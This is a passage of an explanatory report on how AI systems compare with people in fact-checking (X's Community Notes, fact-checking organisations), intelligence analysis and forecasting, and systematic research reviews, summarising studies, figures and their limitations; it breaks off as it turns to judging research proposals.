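Raters can give reasons for their ratings. They credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58% compared with 51%) and called them argumentative or biased less often (15% compared with 22%). But among less than fully positive ratings, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24% and 23%). So the AI's advantage seems to come from sourcing and tone, and these reasons show no sign that its notes contain fewer errors.

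The AI's clearest weakness was correcting posts that needed no correction. Raters cited the lack of need for a correction in 37% of their less positive ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. R Street describes a note in which the AI correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Such notes can be accurate, so testing only the AI's verdicts would not reveal the problem.

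### How much people still decide

X's own AI, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that raters approved, though its notes received only 22% of all ratings. When both it and another writer proposed a note on a post, it was first 60% of the time. People and AI together had 86% more notes approved per day in September 2026 than just before AI writers started a year earlier.

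Most of this growth adds to the notes others were already producing, but some may replace them. If the Community Writer still had its June share in September, all other writers combined produced about a tenth fewer approved notes than before AI arrived. R Street found that in early 2026 people were still writing about as many notes as before, so they may be losing the competition for ratings rather than giving up.

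AI has made drafting faster, but approval still takes hours. In R Street's data, among notes that got a verdict, the median time to get one was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. Most notes never got a verdict. Raters' time is therefore the scarce resource, and the Community Writer saves it by predicting what they will approve.

Over four weeks in June, its largest feed contained about 683,000 posts. A model discarded 83% of them as unlikely to get an approved note. The writer drafted notes for about 77,000 posts, and after further AI checks it submitted notes on about 9,000. Raters approved notes on 946 of those posts. Another model deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

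AI both drafts notes and chooses which of its drafts people see, by predicting which ones they will approve. People therefore never see a true and important note that the AI wrongly expects them to reject. Their main protection is that they can still write notes themselves. Among posts with an approved note, 30% had no AI note.

Human raters would be hard to replace with AI. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tested AI models on notes from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that the models' judgments of quality matched people's only weakly.

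Control over drafting has also become concentrated. Indicator, a news site, reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X started Community Notes to avoid central control of fact-checking, but its own software now writes most of the notes people see. Raters can reject a biased note but can't easily notice bias in which posts get notes.

Approval also fails as a safeguard if a draft spreads before raters vote on it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that wrongly dated a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that has since disappeared. Raters did stop other bad drafts, including one that called the sitting president, Donald Trump, a "private citizen".

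### Asking people to improve the draft

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which give people a larger role. An AI drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts. The final versions had higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts, but only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, far below the rates for notes written by AI alone or by people alone.

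One reason is that few people took part. The median collaborative note had 5 raters, counting everyone who rated any version, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Suggesting an edit takes more effort than clicking a rating, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The posts may also have been harder, since 77% had no other proposed note. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings over from one version to the next, so that a revised note doesn't start with none.

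### What professional fact-checkers hand over

For the most part, professional fact-checkers use AI to gather material but make the judgments themselves. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. In 2025, 53% had made AI part of their regular work and another 28% had tested it. They used it for research (77%) and translation (56%) much more than for writing or editing (31%).

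Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, uses software to find claims that may be worth checking, while people choose what to investigate and publish. The software processes more than 300,000 sentences a day, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network. It labels each sentence by type and drops predictions, which nobody can verify yet. Full Fact says this and similar filtering reduces hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. The software then looks for matches with earlier fact-checks, even when the wording has changed. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes using newer generative models to find health claims worth checking in videos, but not to decide whether they are true.

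Choosing which claims to check is also a judgment, and on X, AI does it worse than any of the other judgments. A newsroom that uses AI to filter claims should regularly have someone read a random sample of what the filter rejects.

*Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports interviews with 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations. The fact-checkers treated AI as an assistant in work that people lead, and reported invented facts, sources they couldn't trace and poor results in some languages. Their reasons for limiting automation included fairness and accountability as well as accuracy, so better AI would address only some of them.

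*Fact-checking at a crossroads*, which draws on interviews from the same project, proposes splitting the work by how much is at stake. AI would sort incoming posts, volunteers would use AI drafts to handle minor claims, and professionals would investigate complex or high-stakes ones. Professionals would therefore still see important claims that the AI got confidently wrong, which they would miss if people were sent only the claims the AI was unsure about. But the AI would have to recognise which claims are important, and the proposal is based on interviews rather than a trial.

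### An agent that checks photos overnight

In *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026), Mike Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, argues that this cautious division is already out of date. He describes giving an AI agent 82 photos from X and leaving it to work overnight. By morning it had written a sourced explanation for each photo.

One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an interview implying that they met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and that version didn't come out until June 2005. It traced another picture, of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, to a 2023 film-set photo of him in a miniskirt and a black T-shirt.

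Looking up the Xbox release date was a good check that few people would have thought to make. Caulfield predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising AI that works through claims in batches. Only 6% of organisations in the network's survey expected AI to take the lead within three years, but they answered in February, and their expectations are weak evidence against a working system.

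Caulfield's test shows that an agent can produce detailed checks in bulk without supervision. He reports no error count and no comparison with people or with independent reference answers, so the test doesn't show how often the checks are wrong. Even if all 82 checks were right, the agent's true error rate could be nearly 4%. The examples he shows are ones that impressed him.

Caulfield still says that the output "requires human validation", and the time this takes determines how much work the agent saves. At ten minutes each, validating 82 checks would take nearly 14 hours. A quick read would take less time, but the reviewer would see a finished explanation with a verdict, the kind of display that led people to accept wrong answers in experiments. For a couple of photos, Caulfield also checked for SynthID, a hidden watermark in some AI-generated images that his agent couldn't read. He did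 this by hand in about thirty seconds, and it showed that someone had made or edited one picture of John F. Kennedy with AI.

A newsroom could turn this demonstration into a test by mixing in photos whose origins it already knows, including genuine ones that look fake. It could then record how many errors the agent makes, what share of them reviewers catch, and how many minutes reviewers spend checking.

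### What readers do with an AI fact-check

A correct fact-check is useful only if readers believe it. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks by people, and the rest saw none. The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

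Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, though this difference could be due to chance. Belief in true headlines fell by 13 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when its response was "unsure", perhaps because readers took this to mean "possibly true".

ChatGPT was accurate only on false headlines in this study, though people often cite the study as evidence that accurate AI fact-checks don't help readers. It correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely labelled correctly. The experiment therefore tested the quality of the fact-checks as much as whether they came from people or AI.

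A current model with web search should confirm many more true headlines, so the average result is a poor guide to what readers would do now. The harm from mislabelled true headlines is more likely to persist, because it happens when readers believe the AI, and they have more reason to believe a more accurate one. In the experiment by Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, mostly correct scores did make crowdworkers more accurate.

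Whether readers trust a fact-check is separate from whether it helps them. In *When an AI Says It Is False* (2026), Liao, Lee and colleagues showed 291 Americans posts that either an AI or people had supposedly flagged as false. Participants trusted AI more if they thought machines were objective, and less if they thought machines lacked human judgment. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, these effects cancelled out, leaving overall trust in AI and people equal. Participants trusted AI to spot suspicious wording and humans to piece evidence together. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks AI can be much better than people at sifting evidence, despite what the public believes.

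*Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) found a clearer preference in an experiment with 480 people. Participants rated the quality of fact-checks lower when they were attributed to AI alone and higher when they were attributed to people and AI together. This supports the argument by Li and colleagues that human approval makes AI's work more acceptable. On X, AI notes are labelled as such, but their better sourcing and tone seem to have outweighed any prejudice against AI among raters.

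The preference for joint work could also tempt a newsroom to make its AI fact-checks seem more credible by naming a human reviewer who barely looked at them. In the network's survey, 40% of organisations said they tell readers when AI played a significant part in a fact-check. Readers would learn more if these organisations also told them what a person had checked.

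## Intelligence analysis and forecasting

Fact-checkers can usually publish their sources, but intelligence analysts often can't because much of their evidence is classified. Some of the analysts' sources may also be trying to fool them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, almost everything US agencies had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, cites an official commission's findings that analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence and that policymakers didn't hear about the signs that Curveball was lying.

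An AI that accurately summarised those reports would have repeated the lie. The fact-checker in Jain and colleagues' study checked quotations word for word, which confirms only that a source said something, not that it was true.

Analysts may also wait years to learn whether they were right, or never find out, so they get little feedback and researchers have few reference answers to score them against. Their conclusions are usually probabilities, which NATO expresses in standard terms. "Highly likely" means more than 90%, "likely" 60% to 90%, "even chance" 40% to 60%, "unlikely" 10% to 40%, and "highly unlikely" less than 10%. Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on how good the evidence is, so they can call an event "highly likely" with only moderate confidence. A fact-checking AI's confidence, by contrast, is its estimated chance of being right.

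### From a question to an assessment

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) shows the steps in an exercise based on a real case. On 4 April 2017, sarin gas killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The US, British, French and German governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped it. Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit an insurgent store of poison gas. In the exercise, a military commander wants a written briefing a few days after the attack.

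The first step is to turn the commander's need into questions, such as who controlled the town and who released the gas. Then the agencies collect material, which could include informants' reports, satellite images, intercepted messages and news articles. Someone translates, decodes and sorts it. Analysts weigh the possible explanations, draft an assessment and send it to the commander, who will probably reply with more questions.

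Sorting, translating and summarising are the most obvious uses for AI. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency wants AI to help its analysts search huge stores of data, and that its cybersecurity chief expects work that takes days or weeks to go "much faster". The CIA's OSIRIS platform already summarises public material and lets analysts question a chatbot about it, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

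AI can also propose explanations and criticise a draft, which involves it much more closely in the analyst's judgment. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in a CIA journal, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University is concerned that AI influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, before anyone reaches a conclusion. If the AI's first summary of Khan Shaykhun treats the attack as an air strike, the analyst may never look properly at the other explanation.

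A commander who relies on intelligence is further from the evidence than a newspaper reader is. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to an agency. When an analyst passes some of that work to AI, the commander depends on two delegations and can't easily inspect either.

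### What analysts say about trusting AI

Little of the published evidence comes from working analysts, and much of that consists of their own accounts. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022), intelligence professionals each described an incident in which they had gained or lost trust in an AI system at work. Dorton later used the same incidents to study how other people affect a user's trust in the AI.

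Accounts like these can show what makes analysts trust a tool, but not whether the trust was deserved, because nobody scored the tool and the analyst on the same questions. An analyst who stopped using an AI after one memorable mistake may have abandoned a system that was usually more accurate than they were.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues took a more systematic approach. They tested whether a checklist that adapts the US intelligence community's standards for good analysis to AI tools could separate more trustworthy tools from less trustworthy ones. This is a better goal than raising trust in general, though a tool could meet standards for citing sources and stating uncertainty and still give wrong answers.

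Official enthusiasm is mostly about volume and speed. The foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, predicts that AI will bring out new insights and give analysts quick access to far more data. Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, however, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital systems that reward fast, readable work gradually make deep understanding harder, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. If that is right, a trial lasting one afternoon would miss the harm. But the claim is hard to disprove, since a lack of visible errors is consistent with it.

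Pfaff recommends that analysts record which parts of their work came from AI and which prompts they used. That seems worth doing even if Pfaff's wider argument is wrong, because without such a record nobody could later tell whether a bad assessment began with the AI. Pfaff also recommends using several AI models to avoid converging on one answer. This will help less if the models were trained on the same mistake or draw on the same planted story.

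### A trial with intelligence students

Nitzl and colleagues ran the Khan Shaykhun exercise with soldiers on a German master's course in intelligence, who were closer to the profession than the crowdworkers in most experiments. After one exclusion, 14 had an AI tool and 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Both groups worked from the same 50 news articles, of which about a third were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and the rest were irrelevant but contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

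The AI tool answered questions with references to the articles, summarised each article and highlighted names, places and dates. It summarised mostly by cutting parts of sentences, because earlier versions that rephrased the text had tended to add information from the model's training data.

Participants had 25 minutes to answer questions about the attack and five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without AI or a time limit, and their answers served as the reference. The analysts took almost four hours on average.

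The AI group scored 18.2 points and the other group 11.5, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group's probability estimates were also about 18% closer to the experts' on average, though this difference was only just statistically significant. For example, the experts thought it highly unlikely that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the AI group agreed, while the other group on average rated it only as unlikely.

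The next table adds up the scores for the three types of question that Nitzl and colleagues distinguish.

| Type of question | With AI | With keyword search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answer | 7.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| More complex factual answer | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Mostly argument | 5.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| All | 18.2 | 11.5 | 6.7 |

Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the AI helped mainly with direct factual questions and less as questions became more complex and ambiguous. Their results don't support this conclusion well, though it would fit a division in which AI gathers facts and people do the reasoning. The researchers sorted the questions by how clearly the AI group had done better, then looked for what the questions in each category had in common. The AI group still scored about 40% higher on the argumentative questions and 55% higher on the short factual ones. With 29 participants,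 a 40% gain can easily miss statistical significance. Several argumentative questions also came late, when both groups were running out of time.

The AI search got both questions with a false premise wrong, because it always found a passage that looked like an answer. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was "none". Analysts often ask questions that may have no answer in the files, such as where a weapon is hidden when there may be no weapon. A newer model might do better, but an agency should include questions like this in any test.

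The study also has no score for the AI alone, so it shows only that students did better with AI than without it. Its reference answers are experts' opinions, so a participant who saw something the experts had missed would have lost points. The study's timings are not evidence that AI saves time. Nitzl and colleagues suggest they are, because the experts needed almost four hours and the students only half an hour, but the students without AI also had half an hour.

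### Weighing competing explanations

Intelligence agencies teach "structured analytic techniques" to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible story. In one of the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks how each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The aim is to find evidence against an explanation instead of collecting support for a favourite.

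At Khan Shaykhun, sarin in the victims' blood would fit both a chemical attack and a bombed gas store, so it wouldn't help to choose between them, however certain the finding was. Traces of sarin in a bomb crater far from any building would be hard to reconcile with a bombed gas store. Statements from Syria, Russia and Iran might look like three pieces of evidence, but if they all repeat one Syrian report, they should count as one. The same applies to statements from Western governments that rely on one another's intelligence.

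AI could fill in such a table in seconds. *GroundWork* (November 2026), a tool for building and comparing arguments, is designed for this kind of comparison. In an example, an analyst uses five public reports to compare two judgments about the supply of rare-earth magnets. Neither judgment has good support, and the more useful finding is that the evidence doesn't favor one over the other. A chatbot asked which was right might well have picked one. But the evaluation used scenarios and expert feedback, so it can't show whether analysts who use the tool reach better conclusions.

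*Before the Action* (2026) tested how well 15 AI models generate hypotheses. Each model worked on 988 cases, once by answering directly and once by choosing from 12 structured techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses. Another AI model compared the answers. The paper describes the effect of the techniques as "conditional", so telling a model to use them may not improve its work. The researchers also compared the AI judge's choices with those of human annotators, which matters because an AI judge could prefer answers that only look methodical. Even a reliable ranking would show only which model proposes better hypotheses, not whether analysts would use them.

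IARPA's REASON programme leaves the analysis and the writing to people. It funds AI that comments on a draft while the analyst works, much as a grammar checker does, according to IARPA's *REASON* page. The comments point to evidence the analyst hasn't considered, including contrary evidence, and to weak reasoning. HSToday reports that the programme defines evidence as information that supports or opposes a judgment, and weak reasoning as reasoning that either fails to justify the judgment or contains a logical flaw.

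This division has an advantage over showing analysts an AI's verdict, because the analyst has already formed a view and the AI looks for problems with it. A comment such as "this claim depends on one source" is also easy to check. Such a comment might have helped with Curveball if the AI had access to the reports that cast doubt on him, which is far from certain in a secret organisation. However, an analyst may treat a draft as sound once the AI has no more comments, even though problems may remain.

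IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the REASON technology and have an independent team test whether it helped analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. The programme page gives no results, so the design is promising but there is still no public evidence that it works.

### Following advice about an aircraft

The largest experiment in this area used a much simpler task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person saw ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, they then got a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive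 testing and training" or as still in testing, but the suggestion was right half the time in both cases.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. Right and wrong suggestions were equally common, so about half would have contradicted the person's first answer. If people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in a little under half of the disagreements.

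Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how switching varied with people's background in AI. Using a statistical model, they estimate that the chance of switching after an AI suggestion is 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. In their interpretation, the middle group knows enough to feel they understand AI but too little to recognise its limits. The differences are modest, and few people were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both AI knowledge questions fully right.

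Switching includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't always indicate over-reliance. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing obscured, people got 53% right, barely better than guessing. Someone that unsure has good reason to follow a well-tested algorithm, and refusing could be the bigger mistake. A better measure is the share of switches affecting accuracy that improved it. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. So knowing more about AI may help people choose which advice to take, as well as making them take less of it.

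Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for military personnel in this experiment because relatively junior staff identify aircraft. But those staff are trained, and participants who did better in practice were less likely to switch their answers. Participants with a perfect practice score went along with AI suggestions 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who scored zero. Trained staff would therefore probably defer less than these participants did. The experiment is even weaker evidence about how analysts would use AI when they have a week to assess conflicting reports.

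### Forecasts can be scored

Geopolitical forecasting is the closest public task with clear answers. Forecasters give probabilities for events such as a ceasefire or an election result, and then everyone waits. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last until the end of the month. If it lasts, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it breaks down, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.

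One forecast says little, because a good forecaster can be unlucky. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part of the formula is unavoidable uncertainty, and the second is the forecaster's error. With a true chance of 80%, an 80% forecast has an expected score of 0.16, while forecasts of 60% and 100% both have an expected score of 0.20. Exaggerating therefore worsens the score as much as hedging by the same amount. The formula also shows that NATO's verbal scale loses little accuracy, because replacing an exact probability with the middle of its range, such as 75% for "likely", adds at most 0.0225 to the expected score.

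IARPA tested combinations of people and machines in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which began in 2017. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe one entry, SAGE, in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*. Over eight months, 1,085 people, some of whom could see forecasts from statistical models, predicted the answers to 398 questions. SAGE was more accurate than a comparison system that used only people. Skilled forecasters also did better when they saw the models' forecasts than when they saw only historical data. These models predated today's language models and were little help on questions that lacked a useful data series.

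In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with a language model as an assistant. One group could consult an assistant told to follow good forecasting practice. A second had an assistant told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had an older model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both newer assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group.

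The biased assistant helped a surprising amount, possibly because it still had relevant information, and an overconfident forecast in the right direction can improve on a layperson's guess. The AI in the film experiments, by contrast, was always wrong. One unusual question also had a large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by about 40% and the biased one by just under 30%. With only six questions, the results depend heavily on how those six events turned out, however many people took part.

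AI working alone has since caught up with very good human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 on its ForecastBench test, where lower is better. The best language model tested scored 0.101, and the institute projected that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026. The investment firm Bridgewater reported in November 2025 that its AIA Forecaster had already done so. With the stronger models now available, an agency should expect AI alone to be at least competitive with skilled people on public questions of this kind.

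People's forecasts may still improve the accuracy of AI forecasts. On questions from busy prediction markets, where traders bet on events and the price works as a probability, the AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone. This complementarity came from combining forecasts statistically, not from having a person read the AI's advice and decide. Some traders may use AI, so the market may not be a purely human source.

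These scores don't transfer directly to intelligence work. Forecasting tournaments use questions with a clear answer and a deadline, and ForecastBench includes many about economic and other data series. An analyst may have to judge what a government intends, or whether a weapon exists, with no date by which the answer will be known. A warning can also change the outcome, so a forecast that correctly warns of a planned attack gets a bad score if the government prevents it.

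The scoring method carries over better. Analysts who already use NATO's scale could record a probability before seeing the AI's, and the agency could later score the person, the AI and the average of the two whenever the outcome became known. Agencies may have run trials like this in secret, but the public evidence includes no such comparison for working analysts. The comparison would be useful because an analyst with classified reports has information that a public AI lacks, which should make combining their forecasts more valuable than it is in a tournament. That information could also make the combined forecast less accurate if it came from a fabricator like Curveball.

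## Research synthesis and the judgment of research

Anyone can recheck a review of published research, whereas intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right. In a systematic review, researchers fix a question in advance, look for every relevant study and combine the results by written rules. Many reviews take more than a year. Each step leaves a record that others can score, so researchers can tell fairly precisely which steps AI does better than people. Deciding which research is worth doing is much harder to score, and many expect people to keep making those decisions.

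### Finding the studies

Researchers might conduct a review to find out whether a drug lowers blood pressure in adults over 60. They write rules for which studies count, such as randomised trials lasting at least eight weeks, and search databases with terms broad enough to find every study that qualifies. The search can return thousands of records. They then screen these, removing any that don't fit the rules.

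In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues compared an AI system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on screening and on data extraction, which is copying facts and numbers from each study. Otto-SR takes over after the search.

| Task | Measure | otto-SR alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 32,357 records from 5 reviews | Sensitivity | 96.7% | 81.7% |
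| Screening the same records | Specificity | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracting 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | Accuracy | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of eligible studies that the screener keeps, and specificity is the share of ineligible records that it rejects. Suppose a search returns 5,000 records, of which 60 are eligible, and both screeners perform as they did in the test.

| Result | otto-SR | People |
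|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies kept | 58 | 49 |
| Eligible studies missed | 2 | 11 |
| Ineligible records kept | 104 | 94 |
| All records sorted correctly | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The two are equally accurate overall, and rejecting every record unread would be more accurate than either, at 98.8%. But wrongly rejecting a study is much worse than wrongly keeping one, because nobody looks at a rejected study again, while a reviewer can discard a wrongly kept record later in a few minutes.

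One missed study can change a review's conclusion. Reviewers often combine trials by giving the more precise ones more weight:

combined effect = sum of (effect ÷ SE²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ SE²)

The standard error (SE) measures how far chance could have moved a trial's result. Suppose the trials that the reviewers found together show a fall in blood pressure of 3.0 points, with an SE of 1.6. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 6.1, so the drug might do nothing. Suppose also that the screener missed a trial that showed a fall of 4.0 points, with an SE of 2.0. Adding it gives a combined fall of 3.4 points and an interval from 0.9 to 5.8, which no longer includes zero. Without that trial, the reviewers would have called the drug unproven even though the published evidence supported it.

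If screeners miss studies at random, the review mostly loses precision. It is worse if they tend to miss a particular kind. For example, if they tend to miss trials with disappointing results that the abstract barely mentions, the review will overestimate the combined effect.

Screening tests can also overstate a tool's performance if they include too large a share of eligible records. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tried six models on 23 reviews, starting with a development set that had equal numbers of eligible and ineligible records. On a set like that, 98% of the records that otto-SR kept would be eligible, but only 36% would be in the example above, where 60 of the 5,000 records are eligible. To estimate how much reading a tool will leave, a team needs a test with a realistic share of eligible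 records.

### When the original reviewers were wrong

Cao and colleagues had otto-SR redo 12 reviews published by Cochrane, an international organisation known for rigorous reviews of health research. The system processed 146,276 records, and two people reviewed every discrepancy. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers found 64, and it wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review.

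If the AI had been graded against the original reviews, at least 50 of those 114 studies would have counted as mistakes. Its precision, the share of the studies it kept that were eligible, would have appeared to be at most 56%.

Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, because otto-SR updated the reviews as well as repeating them. But the first version of the paper (2025) reports a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had likely missed. About a quarter of the reviews had more than six such studies.

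After people had verified the AI's work, the new data made an effect statistically significant in two of the 12 reviews and no longer significant in one.

This also affects how to read the screening figures, because the reference answers were the original reviewers' own decisions. Some of the records that otto-SR was counted as wrong for keeping may have been eligible. Its higher sensitivity means that it kept the studies the original reviewers had included more often than other trained people did.

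Redoing the 12 reviews took two days. The first version of the paper estimates that conventional methods would have taken about 12 work-years, but nobody timed people doing the same work. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system had not been released as of 2026, so other teams can't easily test it on their own reviews.

### Extracting the data

Extracting data from a study often requires some reasoning. Training slides from Cochrane show a language model calculating the number of women in a trial of the drug bimekizumab. The article gave the total number of participants and the share who were men, so the model subtracted. It reported 17 women in the placebo group, or 40.5%, which implies 25 men out of 42. A person checking this figure won't find "17" in the article and has to redo the subtraction.

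Missing values are harder to catch than wrong ones. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that all the models it tested were precise but had poor recall, meaning that the information they extracted was usually right but they left out key information. Prompts tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%. Someone who compares each extracted value with the article will notice a wrong number, but can't tell from the list of values what is missing. A fixed form would be safer because an omission would show up as a blank.

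*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic test, run within six reviews already under way. In one arm, Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other people did all the work. Adjudicators who didn't know which arm the data came from judged the differences. Extraction with AI was more than 90% accurate, slightly better than extraction by people alone.

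The design shows whether people do better with AI, but it includes no score for unchecked AI output, so it can't show whether the person improved on the AI. The Claude models, from version 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date. Gartlehner and Kugley acknowledge that classifying the errors required subjective judgment and that tracking how long people spent was hard.

The experiment by Irons and colleagues helps with the missing comparison. People who checked an AI's answers against the whole article rejected 74% of the wrong ones but also 9% of the right ones. Of 1,000 values from otto-SR, about 69 would be wrong and 931 right, so people checking them at the same rates would catch about 51 errors and reject 84 correct values. The data would improve if a second person looked up every rejected value, but could easily get worse if the checkers replaced those values with their own guesses.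 Experienced reviewers would presumably reject fewer correct values than those participants, who had more reason to be suspicious because 30% of the answers they saw were wrong.

Comparing two extractions of the same data may be an easier way to decide what people should check. Slides from the EPPI Centre, a research centre for evidence reviews, describe an earlier test in which researchers ran the same extraction twice. The two runs agreed on 93.4% of the data, and with one exception the errors fell on different variables each time. Comparing the runs would have flagged nearly all the errors, leaving a person to check about one value in fifteen. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* applies the same idea with two different models, imitating the usual practice of two reviewers extracting data separately.

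However, the earlier test used well-written reports of drug trials and included only three cases of missing data. If an article is badly written, both runs might misread it in the same way, and their agreement would hide the mistake.

### Bias, synthesis and certainty

Reviewers next assess each study's risk of bias, meaning how far its design could have distorted the result. For example, a trial in which patients knew which treatment they were getting might exaggerate the benefit. This assessment takes judgment, and otto-SR's ratings were close to the reference ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, it scored 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

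Cao and colleagues report no human score on this task. Their measure, Gwet's AC2, can give partial credit for near misses, and it can be high when most studies deserve the same rating, so a score of 0.98 doesn't mean the AI got 98% of the hard cases right. *Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* tested the older GPT-4o, and according to a summary of the paper, the model's accuracy varied between types of bias.

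Software calculates the combined result, but someone has to decide which studies are similar enough to combine. Reviewers then rate how certain the conclusion is, usually as high, moderate, low or very low. They might lower the rating if the trials' results conflict or if most trials enrolled younger patients than the question was about.

Otto-SR's validation doesn't cover these two decisions, the choice of question, or the design of the search. So the evidence that AI outperforms people is for the middle of a review, the most laborious part. There is much less evidence about the beginning and the end, partly because it's hard to say what the right answer would be, so it doesn't follow that people are better at those steps.

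The RAISE guidance on responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis, which Cochrane and partner organisations endorse, makes a review's human authors responsible for it, including for how they use AI. It doesn't settle which steps people should do and which AI should do. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* notes that the field hasn't yet agreed how good AI must be at each task. The standard should probably be how well people do the same task. Requiring 95% sensitivity from AI while accepting 82% from people would make reviews worse.

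### Judging proposals before anyone has results

If AI can do the middle of a review, people might keep the job of deciding what to investigate. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong writer frmsaul (2026) argues that AI can take on "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can measure, while people decide which numbers are worth raising and why.

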